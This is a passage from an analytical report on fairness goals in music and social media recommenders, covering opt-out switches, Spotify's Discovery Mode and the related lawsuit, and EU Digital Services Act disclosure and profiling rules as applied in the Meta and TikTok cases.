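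More fundamentally, the paper does not report whether the recommended songs matched the settings. In the film experiment, a single sentence raised perceived fairness even when the list had not changed, and a slider could have the same effect. A better test would compare three groups, with working sliders, sliders that do nothing, and no sliders. If the first two groups gave equally high ratings, people would be responding to the feeling of control rather than to the recommendations.

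Sliders do suit listeners in one way, because listeners want different things at different times. *User insights on diversity in music recommendation lists* found that preferred levels of diversity varied widely between people and within the same person, often with mood. Most participants thought diversity helped them discover music, but warned that too much could be unsatisfying. A setting that a listener chooses once and never changes will therefore sometimes be wrong for her, though probably less often than one that a designer chooses for everyone.

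### What opting out costs artists

If listeners can turn a fairness goal off, some will, and the artists it was meant to help will lose exposure. Suppose a music service recommends 20 songs to each of 1,000 listeners, and a fairness goal reserves four of each listener's 20 places for songs by under-exposed artists. Those artists then get 4,000 of the 20,000 places, or 20%. If 300 listeners switch the goal off and these songs disappear from their lists, the artists lose 1,200 places and keep 2,800, or 14% of the total.

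In general, if a share *s* of listeners switch the goal off, and under-exposed artists have a share *f* of places with the goal and *b* without it, their overall share is

(1 − *s*) × *f* + *s* × *b*

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Under-exposed artists' share of places |
|---|---|
| Nobody can switch the goal off | 20% |
| 30% of listeners switch it off, and the songs vanish from their lists | 14% |
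| 30% switch it off, but their ordinary lists still contain 5% of such songs | 15.5% |
| 30% switch it off, the songs vanish, and these listeners see half of all recommendations | 10% |
| The goal is off by default, and 30% switch it on | 6% |

The default makes the largest difference. If 30% of listeners change the setting, artists get 14% of places when the goal is on by default but only 6% when it is off by default. People often leave a setting unchanged, as many participants did with the nationality slider, so a platform that offers a choice still strongly influences the outcome.

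The platform could try to make up the loss by giving under-exposed artists more places in the remaining lists. It would have to raise their share there from 20% to about 29% to get back to 20% overall. The listeners who had accepted the goal would then see over 40% more of these songs, and more of them might switch it off. If another 100 of the original 1,000 did so, the overall share would fall to about 17%, and the platform would need 33% in the remaining lists to return to 20%.

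However, if listeners can turn the goal off, the artists may lose a smaller share of their plays than of their places. Suppose people who keep the goal on play 30% of the songs it adds, while those who want to turn it off would play only 10%. Without a switch, the 4,000 places lead to 960 plays, 840 of them from listeners who would keep the goal on. With a switch, the artists keep those 840 plays, so they lose 12.5% of their plays and 30% of their places.

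This argument works only if the people who opt out really are less interested. Ungruh's participants picked little-known songs when the list was full of them, and did not seem less satisfied. Some people who switch off a goal called "fairness" might have enjoyed the songs, and the artists would then lose listeners because of the label. A more informative label, such as "new and lesser-known artists", might put fewer people off.

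Choice can also help artists. In the slider study, the average popularity setting was 45, slightly towards niche songs. If a service gave little-known songs 20% of places at the midpoint, rising steadily to 40% at 0 and falling to none at 100, an average setting of 45 would give them 22%. The preference is too slight, and the sample too small and too young, to predict what users of a real service would do. But the result is a reason not to assume that listeners given a choice will always avoid unknown artists.

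A platform could avoid all these losses by keeping the goal secret, but it would then be relying on listeners who would refuse if asked. For music, a visible switch seems a reasonable compromise, because listeners have no duty to like a particular singer and the artists keep the listeners willing to hear them. The case for a switch is weaker on a job site. If the goal exists to stop qualified women from missing out on work, an employer's dislike of it is a poor reason to let them turn it off.

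The label on a switch also has to be accurate. Turning off the fairness goal would not produce a purely personalised list if other aims, such as paid promotion of songs, still affected the order. If the platform labels the result "based only on your taste", it has to remove those aims too.

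## Spotify's Discovery Mode and the lawsuit over “personalized” playlists

Spotify runs a paid promotion programme called Discovery Mode, in which artists and labels accept lower royalties and Spotify becomes more likely to recommend their songs in personalised playlists. A subscriber sued the company over the programme in 2025. Spotify's researchers have also studied how to recommend a fairer mix of artists, so the company provides examples of both commercial and fairness goals.

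### A fairness score for playlists

Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, studied how far Spotify could promote fairness to artists before listeners became less satisfied. They gave each playlist two scores. Relevance estimated how well the playlist suited a particular listener. For fairness, they sorted artists into bins by popularity and rewarded playlists that drew on many bins:

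fairness = Σ √(number of the playlist's artists in each bin)

The table shows how this works for playlists of nine artists, with three bins for simplicity.

| Stars | Mid-level artists | Little-known artists | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 3.00 |

Because of the square root, the first artist from a bin adds more than later ones. Replacing one star with a little-known artist achieves more than a third of the possible gain. But nine little-known artists score no better than nine stars, so the formula measures how varied the artists' popularity is. It also doesn't account for the order of the songs, although an artist at the end of a playlist probably gets fewer plays.

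Mehrotra and colleagues compared several ways of combining the two scores. One was a weighted sum, as in the shop example. Another chose the fairest playlist among those that were relevant enough. They also designed a version that accounted for each listener's tolerance for fair playlists, much as the Kiva algorithm did for regions.

The researchers estimated the effects from existing records instead of testing every version on live users. This requires records of what people saw when the system chose partly at random, with known probabilities. If the system picked one of four playlists at random, a new rule would have made the same pick about a quarter of the time. The researchers can look at how listeners responded in those cases and count each response four times.

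The paper reports that fairness to artists rose substantially without a noticeable decline in estimated satisfaction. That fits the TV 2 trial and the music experiment with 40 listeners. But the researchers inferred satisfaction from listening behaviour, and someone who leaves a playlist running while cooking may not be enjoying it much.

Later research at Spotify considered promotion alongside fairness. Mehrotra's *Multi-objective diversification via Submodular Counterfactual Scoring for Track Sequencing on Spotify* lists artists' exposure and the platform's promotions among the goals a recommender may have to balance. *Mostra* (Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that orders songs by four objectives, called satisfaction, discovery, exposure and boost. Both papers treat an artist's exposure and a platform's promotion as the same kind of mathematical problem, but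 they do not establish how Spotify's live system works.

### What artists give up and what they get

Artists and labels using Discovery Mode choose the songs they most want to promote. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode* page, the system then adds this choice as a signal to the algorithms behind personalised listening. The signal makes Spotify more likely to recommend the song but does not guarantee it, and the system registers when a listener does not engage with the song.

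Spotify takes a 30% commission on the recording royalties from every stream of an enrolled song in the parts of the app where Discovery Mode operates. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists these as Radio, Autoplay and the Daily, Artist, Mood, Decade and Genre Mixes. Spotify charges no upfront fee and takes no commission on streams elsewhere.

Artists who enrol through Spotify's own tool need at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs. Each song must have been out for at least 30 days and had at least 20 recent streams in the places where Discovery Mode operates. These rules exclude many of the musicians a fairness goal would be most likely to help, although Spotify promotes the programme as open to artists at any stage of their career.

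Artists can gain listeners and still lose money, because the commission also applies to streams they would have had anyway. Suppose a song earns $400 a month from Radio, Autoplay and the Mixes. The commission reduces that to $280, so streams there have to rise by about 43% to make up the difference. If they rise by only 20%, the artist receives $336 and is $64 worse off, unless new fans also play the song elsewhere.

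Spotify's statistical modelling of Discovery Mode shows average increases of 50% in saves, 44% in additions to users' playlists and 37% in follows during the first month. These figures do not show whether artists earned more. Spotify also suggests enrolling songs when they are going viral or when a new release is coming. Interest might rise at those times anyway, and Spotify's page does not explain whether the modelling allows for this.

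### A possible race to the bottom

In a letter to Spotify's chief executive, the House Judiciary Committee (2021) warned that Discovery Mode might start a "race to the bottom", with artists feeling they had to accept lower royalties to get noticed. For example, suppose two similar songs share 200 streams, with each stream worth one unit of royalties. If only one song enrols, it takes 60 streams from the other.

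| Who enrols | Song A earns | Song B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Only A | 112 | 40 |
| Only B | 40 | 112 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |

Each artist earns more by enrolling, whatever the other does. But if both enrol, each gets the same number of streams as before and earns 30% less. The example assumes that total listening stays the same and that enrolling strongly affects what Spotify recommends. If Discovery Mode helped people find music they would otherwise have missed, both artists might gain.

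In *Dance to My Tune!*, Gambato and Sandrini (2025) study the platform's incentives with a fuller economic model, in which one platform streams music from two labels. Listeners can choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the platform choose. The platform saves money by steering them towards the cheaper label's music. But if it steers too much, they choose more songs themselves and will pay less for their subscription.

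In this model, Discovery Mode can help a label if its discount persuades the platform to promote music it would not otherwise have favoured. The platform benefits too. But if the platform already favours one label, the rival can offer a discount to reverse the bias. The favoured label then has to offer one as well to keep its position, and only the platform gains. In both situations, listeners have to work harder to correct their recommendations.

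The model assumes that listeners don't anticipate bias when they let the platform choose background music. It also predicts how a profit-seeking monopoly would behave, so we can't use it to measure how much Spotify has changed anyone's recommendations.

### What Spotify tells listeners

Spotify's public guide to its recommendations, last updated in March 2026, says the most important input is a user's "taste profile", which Spotify builds from actions such as searching, listening, skipping and saving. The guide also says commercial considerations, including the cost of content, may influence recommendations, and gives Discovery Mode as an example. The programme does not operate in editorial playlists, which Spotify's music editors put together.

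Spotify's terms of use contain a broader warning that commercial considerations, including agreements with third parties, may influence the selection and placement of content in any part of the service, according to ConductAtlas' *Spotify Terms and Conditions*.

Spotify discloses Discovery Mode. A listener who reads the guide learns that payment may affect her Daily Mix, but not which songs it affects. The playlist's byline is "Made for", followed by her username. According to an article published by Starlight PR, there was no sign that Spotify planned to label the enrolled songs.

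Spotify could probably add such labels, since it already has to identify these streams to charge the commission. Listeners might overestimate the effect of payment, because Spotify would have recommended some of the labelled songs anyway. But the artists pay commission on those streams too, so a label saying "The artist accepted a lower royalty to promote this song" would be accurate.

Spotify may have a commercial reason to avoid labels. TechRadar's *Loyal Spotify users are angry again* reports that sponsored recommendations on the home page, which look like advertising, have annoyed users, especially those who pay for Premium. Labels on songs in a personalised playlist might annoy them too.

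### The case against “made just for you”

Genevieve Capolongo, a subscriber in New York, sued Spotify's US company on 4 November 2025 on behalf of users nationwide. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2025), she argues that Spotify sells playlists "made just for you" while hidden commercial incentives affect what people hear. She says that she has long preferred music outside the mainstream, but that Spotify kept recommending major-label artists such as Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber.

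Capolongo calls this a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying someone to promote music. Record companies used to pay radio DJs, and in 1960 Congress made it a crime to broadcast paid promotions without disclosing them. Some in the industry say these rules do not apply to streaming services. Capolongo instead relies mainly on New York's laws against deceptive business practices and false advertising. In the 2000s, New York's attorney general used the deceptive practices law against record labels and radio companies and reached several multi-million-dollar settlements.

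She acknowledges that the app contains a notice about commercial influence, but argues that it does not correct the false impression because users see it only after subscribing, and only if they open a menu called "About Recommendations". She adds that the notice does not identify which songs are promotions. This last objection is hard to answer, because listeners cannot treat promoted songs differently if they do not know which ones they are.

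Capolongo's experience is weaker evidence that payments changed her recommendations, because popularity bias could lead a recommender to suggest Drake to someone with unusual tastes even if nobody had paid. The complaint also combines several practices that need different evidence. Spotify openly describes Discovery Mode but forbids paying for playlist placement, and the claim that such payments happen anyway relies on press reports and industry insiders. Major labels may also get better treatment because Spotify needs their catalogues.

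The main question is what Spotify promises when it describes a playlist as "made just for you". A Daily Mix can draw heavily on a listener's habits and still give some songs a paid advantage. It would then be personalised in the ordinary sense, but not purely personalised. Capolongo needs to show that reasonable users would take Spotify's phrases to mean that payment doesn't influence which songs are chosen. This is close to the first premise of the deception argument discussed in connection with Kiva.

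The consumer research Capolongo cites only partly supports this. In one survey, 71% of consumers expected companies to provide personalised interactions. Like the people interviewed about Kiva, these consumers may want recommendations that suit them without assuming that personal fit alone determines the order. Capolongo also cites research in which people were less willing to accept recommendations they knew were sponsored. This supports her case better, because it suggests that knowing about payments would affect users' choices.

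### No ruling on the allegation

Spotify responded by asking the judge to send Capolongo's claims to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide the dispute. It might answer the allegation itself along the lines of its public guide, where it says that it puts listeners' satisfaction first, recommends only songs they will probably enjoy, and treats Discovery Mode as one signal among others.

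On 30 April 2026, Judge John Koeltl granted Spotify's request. Koeltl's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) also dismissed the class claims with prejudice, so Capolongo cannot bring them again. She can still pursue her own claims in arbitration, and the court case is on hold until the arbitration ends.

No court has ruled on whether Spotify's “personalized” playlists deceive listeners. Koeltl decided only who should hear the dispute. Capolongo accepted Spotify's terms when she tapped "Create account" in 2021. Spotify later notified her of new terms, and she kept using and paying for the service without opting out of the changes to the arbitration agreement.

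Capolongo objected that the arbitration service charges a $215 filing fee, while her losses were only about $5 to $21. Koeltl replied that filing in federal court costs more, $405, and that the arbitrator can make the losing side pay. He added in a footnote that her real complaint was that her individual damages gave her too little incentive to pursue the case. The Supreme Court has allowed companies to use arbitration agreements to rule out class actions even in that situation.

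The incentive may be stronger than those losses suggest. *Spotify Payola Class Action* (Levine, 2026) explains that New York's false advertising law lets a successful plaintiff claim $500 if her actual losses are smaller. Some social media posts wrongly described this as a payment any subscriber could collect. In June 2026, the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow invited Spotify users to sign up for claims of "$500 or more", but has since closed the offer to new clients.

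Individual claims may therefore continue, but arbitration is private, so even if one user wins, other listeners may not find out what the evidence showed.

### Independent advice and fifteen other objectives

Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, offer a way to compare Spotify's fairness goal with its commercial one. They study platforms that both influence what users choose and control the visibility businesses need to reach them. Their benchmark is independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no other interests would recommend, and they identify fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform to depart from it.

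| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Gains now | Earning from other firms' sales, selling the platform's own offers, getting more money from users, sponsored recommendations, creating space for advertising, learning users' preferences |
| Gains later | Engagement and retention, shaping perceptions, steering demand for operational reasons, making users depend on related services, protecting the platform's position as a gateway |
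| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties, ideological and social influence, welfare and the public interest, safety and integrity |

Discovery Mode fits best under sponsored recommendations, although its commission also resembles a charge on other firms' sales. Fairness to artists seems to belong under welfare and the public interest, but the motives can overlap. Bugliarello and colleagues justify goals for artists and the platform as good for the service's long-term health, so Spotify might promote lesser-known artists partly to keep them on the platform.

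A platform can depart from independent advice without doing anything wrong. When it removes dangerous content, for example, it pursues a goal other than matching the user's taste, and most users would probably approve. But the classification shows that a fairness goal needs a justification too, even if people find it more appealing than a commission.

Franck and Peitz also conclude that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on very large platforms known as gatekeepers, does not regulate this power over recommendations as such. The Act protects certain user choices and businesses' access through duties on ranking, data and transparency, and through rules against evading those duties.

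One duty bars gatekeepers from self-preferencing, which means favouring their own products or services over those of others. CERRE's *The Prohibition of Self-Preferencing in the DMA* (2022) discusses examples such as Amazon's shop and Google's search results. This ban does little to support Capolongo's argument. BEUC's *Cosmetic compliance* (2026) examines the gatekeepers Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, but not Spotify. Even if a gatekeeper sold extra visibility to outside artists, that would differ from favouring its own music. Other EU rules on disclosure may apply more widely.

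### One song, three possible reasons

Suppose a song by a lesser-known singer appears first in a listener's Daily Mix, ahead of a song with a score of 0.82. The singer's song has a score of 0.85, but the listener cannot see how it got there. In this simplified example, there are three possibilities:

| Reason for first place | Predicted taste | Fairness bonus | Paid bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
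| Taste | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Payment | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The listener sees the same list whether a song gets a bonus for fairness or for payment. Either bonus lowers predicted relevance by the same small amount, so she can't tell which one was applied by how much she likes the song.

She can rule out Discovery Mode for songs in editorial playlists and songs released less than 30 days ago, because it does not apply to them. But she cannot tell whether payment helped an older song in a Daily Mix. The singer's modest popularity doesn't help her tell, because both a fairness goal and Discovery Mode may promote artists who are not yet stars.

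A platform's language can add to the confusion. On Spotify's promotional page, the chief executive of the music company Believe praises Discovery Mode's "democratizing power" for independent artists. The programme may well help some of them, which is possible in Gambato and Sandrini's model, but that would not make it a fairness measure.

A better test is how an artist gains and loses the extra exposure. Under provider fairness, the platform should be able to state a standard, such as a minimum share of exposure for artists it rarely recommends, and an artist would keep the benefit as long as she qualified. Under Discovery Mode, an eligible artist gets the benefit by accepting the commission and loses it when she turns the programme off, even if she is as under-exposed as before. A platform could combine the two by offering promotion only to under-exposed artists, but it would then have to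 disclose both the standard and the charge.

Artists could help researchers measure the effect of payment by enrolling a random half of a group of eligible songs and comparing recommendations of the two halves. This would be more reliable than checking whether recommendations of a song increase when campaigns begin on the first day of each month, because artists may enrol songs that are already gaining attention. Researchers could not measure a fairness bonus in the same way, because artists cannot turn it on or off. They would need Spotify's own records of how it scored the songs.

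## What EU law makes platforms disclose about their rankings

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to explain how they rank content. It covers a much wider range of platforms than the Digital Markets Act, which covers only a few gatekeepers, and has applied in full since February 2024. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe it as the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems.

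The Act's rules on recommenders apply to online platforms, which store material that their users supply and make it public at the users' request. Social networks qualify, and so do marketplaces that carry traders' listings, because "users" includes businesses. A newspaper does not normally become a platform just because readers can comment on its articles. The rules therefore probably impose no duties on a site like NU.nl, even if it steers its readers, because its recommender ranks news that the publisher itself is responsible for.

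### Main parameters and a feed without profiling

Article 27 requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of its recommender in plain language in its terms and conditions. The platform must explain why it suggests certain information to a user, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

The platform must also list any options users have for changing the parameters. If it offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the section where the ranking appears. But Article 27 does not require platforms to offer any options.

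Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each of their recommenders that works without profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests or traits. Showing the newest posts first would be one such option. Very large platforms are those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated as such.

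The rules for advertising are stricter. Under Article 26, a platform must mark each advertisement as it appears and identify who paid for it. An item moved up the list to meet a fairness goal needs no such mark. It is less clear whether songs in Spotify's Discovery Mode count as advertisements.

### Analysis: a service that reserves a fifth of its places

The invented music service from the opt-out example reserves four of each listener's 20 places for under-exposed artists. In this version of the example, musicians upload their own songs, and the service is too big for the Act's small-firm exemptions. Article 27 does not mention fairness goals, so whether the service must disclose that it reserves these places is a matter of interpretation, and a court might disagree with the answer given here.

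The service could argue that the rule is not one of its most significant criteria, because it fills 16 of the 20 places by predicted taste and also uses predicted taste to choose which four little-known songs each listener gets. This argument is stronger if the rule changes few songs. If the ordinary lists would already contain three little-known songs, the rule replaces only one song in 20, but if they would contain none, it replaces four.

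However, the parameters also have to explain why a listener sees what she sees. Terms that mention only her taste will mislead her about an unknown singer who would not be on her list without the rule. The service should therefore disclose the rule if it regularly changes people's lists, as a rule covering a fifth of the places probably will.

It is less clear how precise the disclosure must be. Article 27 does not require percentages, and the law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, reads it as not requiring information on every parameter. The table compares four invented sentences that the service might put in its terms.

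| Wording | Names the criterion? | Shows how much it counts? | Gives a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We use many signals to find music you'll love." | No | No | No |
| "An artist's popularity can affect our recommendations." | Partly | No | No |
| "We keep some places for lesser-known artists, who would otherwise rarely appear." | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| "We keep four of your 20 places for artists with under 10,000 monthly listeners, who would otherwise rarely appear." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

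The second sentence is true, but it would also be true of a service that favours stars. The third is probably enough for Article 27. The fourth is better because people can check it, though it still leaves out where on the list the four songs appear. On the attention curve used for the six engineers, the top four of 20 places receive 36% of the exposure and the bottom four receive 13%, so the service could keep its promise and still give these artists much less than a fifth of listeners' attention.

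Even a well-written line in the terms would meet only some of the needs students described in the interviews about Kiva. The fourth sentence defines the goal and discloses the motive, but several students also wanted to know when the goal was affecting their lists, and to be able to turn it off. Article 27 doesn't require a service to put a notice beside the list, or to offer a switch if it has only one way of ordering songs.

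Listeners also have to look for the terms, so a line there will do little to correct a false belief that the page itself encourages, for example with the heading "Chosen purely for your taste" above the list. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it does not apply to practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection. A complaint about the heading might therefore have to rely on one of those laws.

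The line could be useful even if no listener reads it. Very large platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit that covers their duties under Article 27. If the invented service grew large enough, an auditor could compare the four promised places with the lists people received.

### The data protection guidelines of September 2026

A platform that offers a feed without profiling still has to decide how to present it and what data to collect while someone uses it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addresses both decisions in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The GDPR is the EU's main privacy law.

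In the final version, adopted on 17 September 2026, the EDPB asks platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards the one based on profiling. While a user has the option without profiling active, platforms should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile that user.

Without that last rule, a platform could keep building a user's profile in the background for when she switches back, an example the EDPB (2025) gave in its draft. The EDPB added that if someone switches between feeds several times a day, the platform should not profile her while she is using the non-profiled feed. A user who returns to the profiled feed after a few months may therefore find its recommendations out of date.

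The draft attracted 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation, some respondents argued that a restrictive approach would threaten innovation in content curation, while civil society groups stressed the dangers of large-scale personalisation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, objected that neither law requires platforms to present the options equally or bans profiling while the other option is active.

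Meta is right that Article 38 contains neither rule, since it only requires the option to exist. In the draft, the EDPB based the rules on general GDPR principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary. It kept both rules in the final version, but they are the EDPB's interpretation, which a court could reject.

The guidelines may matter more for job platforms. The EDPB thinks that showing someone particular content could sometimes count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, if the consequences for that person are serious. The draft mentioned recommendations of jobs and housing. If a recommendation did count as a decision, the platform would have to give the person meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences, not just the main parameters. On Burke's job site, this might help a woman find out why she never sees the better-paid jobs.

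### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram did not remember when users chose a feed without profiling. The profiled feed came back when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom also complained that the option was hard to find and that users who chose it lost essential functions. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the arguments. With Dutch parliamentary elections due on 29 October, the group used a fast-track procedure.

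The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October that Meta had violated Articles 27 and 38. Under the old design, users had to reselect their preferred feed at least every time they opened Instagram. The court reasoned that choosing a feed without profiling takes deliberate action, and that merely moving around the app is not a decision to undo that choice. It also found that making people choose again on every visit leads to "choice fatigue" and conflicts with Article 25.

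The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last, as SpaceDaily reported. It also ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach from several parts of the apps and websites. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months and any order should apply only until the elections. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to change anything. Fabbri concludes that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That may be too strong, because lawyers often make alternative arguments that are inconsistent with each other.

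Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the judgment and six days after an extended deadline. Around 4% of users had the old interface until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

Meta also appealed, but withdrew most of its objections the day before the hearing and contested only procedural points, especially whether the case had been urgent. In March 2026, the appeal court again ruled for Bits of Freedom and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to €10 million. In EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), the group welcomed the decision as good news for Dutch users.

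Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The case was still pending when Fabbri wrote in July 2026. Fabbri expects that a victory for Bits of Freedom could set a precedent across the EU, while a victory for Meta might allow the company to bring back the old design in the Netherlands.

For now, the ruling protects only Dutch users. Meta argues that the Commission and European regulators should decide the question, not national courts, but by July the Commission had not officially interpreted the relevant part of Article 27. The EDPB's final guidelines do support the court's main point. After the consultation, the EDPB added material on whether very large platforms should keep the feed without profiling until the user actively changes it, and in the guidelines' summary it tells platforms to honour users'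 choices.

### Harm from repetition on TikTok

Articles 34 and 35 of the Act deal with the effects of a ranking rather than its disclosure. Very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including how their recommenders' design contributes to them. These risks include harm to mental well-being, civic debate, media pluralism and the right to non-discrimination. Platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. Adapting the recommender is one of the Act's suggested measures, so a platform might add a diversity or fairness goal partly to comply with the law.

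On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos like it she gets. This can harm her mental health if the videos are about topics such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission objects to how TikTok assessed this risk and how it tried to reduce it.

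Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose legal videos that complied with TikTok's rules. A single video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but the European Commission thinks hundreds of similar ones can damage a young or vulnerable viewer. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evidence.

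Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and challenge it before any final decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

TikTok already has a diversity goal meant to prevent such repetition. Its "dispersion" models are designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could become harmful when viewed repeatedly. The Commission considers these models ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

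Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok rated the risks from online engagement "Medium-High" before its safety measures and "Medium" after them, but did not say how much repetition dispersion allows. Its evidence for the lower rating included removals of videos that broke rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, these removals do not show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves on the site. A more useful test would count how many of a user's next 50 videos share a theme, with and without dispersion.

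Under this finding, TikTok could show that its recommendations closely follow each user's behaviour and still lose, because the Commission sees such close personalisation as part of the problem. The Commission had already reached a similar preliminary view of Meta in July, saying that its "highly personalised recommendations" encouraged compulsive use. The Commission can therefore use EU law to press a platform to personalise less, or to add variety beyond what a user's behaviour suggests.

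The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time, so it is not simply asking for less personalisation. This change would better serve someone who lingers on upsetting videos but would rather not see them. It would not help someone who explicitly asks for extreme dieting videos. To protect her, TikTok would have to limit how often it shows her such videos, against her stated wishes, and that needs a different justification.

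The duties to reduce risks and to disclose parameters are compatible. If dispersion regularly changes what people see next, TikTok should explain it under Article 27, for the same reason as the hypothetical music service should explain its own adjustments. Users would then know that TikTok sometimes holds back videos they would probably watch, and why.

In September 2026, the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from using engagement signals alone to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

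### Whether platforms comply and users switch

There is little evidence on compliance, and some of the clearest comes from disputes. The Amsterdam court found that two of the world's largest social networks did not preserve a basic choice more than a year and a half after the Act took full effect. Its judgment does not show how common the problem is on other platforms. The TikTok finding covers a different duty and is not final.

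Even less is known about how many people use the options. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research on how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to one that doesn't use profiling. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control that Bits of Freedom fought for.

A platform's own usage figures could understate demand for a feed without profiling, especially if the app's design discourages people from choosing it. Suppose 8% of users prefer this feed but select it on only one visit in four, because the app keeps switching back to the profiled one. If they visit as often as everyone else, the records will show the option in use on 2% of visits. A company could present this as proof that few people want it.

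Isola found a related weakness in TikTok's report, which measured user tools by how many people adopted them rather than by their effect. By that measure, a "not interested" button would score well if a million people tapped it, even if they kept getting the same videos.

Meta may have the data for a better study. For about two months, most Dutch users had a design that remembered their choice, while around 4% still had the old one. If Meta assigned people to the old design roughly at random, comparing the two groups would show how much a lasting choice increases use of the feed without profiling. The comparison would be less reliable if, for example, the 4% had older phones or used the apps less often.

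Low use would still be hard to interpret. Some people might have compared the feeds and preferred the profiled one, while others might never have noticed the option or might have kept the default, as many listeners did with the nationality slider. Researchers would need to ask people whether they knew about the option, as well as count how many used it.

### What remains when profiling is off

Profiling and fairness goals are separate parts of a ranking, so a listener who finds the option may be wrong to think it gives her a list without hidden goals. The table shows what a jazz fan might get from a simplified version of the invented music service. The list has three places, and one is reserved for a little-known artist when the fairness goal is on.

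| Profiling | Fairness goal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Jazz hit | Jazz hit | Jazz hit |
| On | On | Jazz hit | Jazz hit | New jazz singer |
| Off | Off | Pop hit | Pop hit | Pop hit |
| Off | On | Pop hit | Pop hit | New pop singer |

Suppose the listener has the second list and wants the service to stop promoting unknown singers. If she turns off profiling, she gets the fourth list, which drops the jazz she liked but still reserves a place for an unknown singer. The service can apply its rule without knowing anything about her, because it only needs to know how popular the artists are.

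The listener also can't discover the rule by using the switch, because the list alone doesn't show why a singer is on it, just as the Daily Mix doesn't show why a song is there. She would have to read about the rule in the terms. To remove it, she would need a second switch, which neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires.

*Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025) describes the Amsterdam ruling as protecting the choice of a chronological feed. A strictly chronological feed would leave no room for a fairness bonus, but Article 38 rules out only profiling, so a platform can offer some other order instead. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB gave the example of a shop that shows everyone its bestselling products first, which requires no personal data. It also listed improving content diversity among the ordinary aims of a recommender.

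These alternatives affect providers very differently. A bestseller list may be worse for little-known artists than a profiled list, which can at least match an obscure jazz pianist with jazz fans. A newest-first list briefly puts every new song at the top, however little known the artist, but it favours artists who release songs more often.

Some fairness and diversity goals depend on profiling. Without it, a site like Kiva could still give every lender the same regional bonus but could not adjust that bonus to each lender's past loans, and a film service could not calibrate a list to a particular viewer.

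Rankings of people are a harder case, because a candidate search that estimates how well someone would do a job is arguably profiling the candidate, even if it uses no data about the recruiter. If Article 38 applied to such a search, the platform might have to offer an order that uses neither the recruiter's history nor those estimates, such as sorting candidates by the date they updated their profiles. That order might also have to exclude any fairness rule based on inferred gender, in which case switching off profiling would remove the fairness goal.
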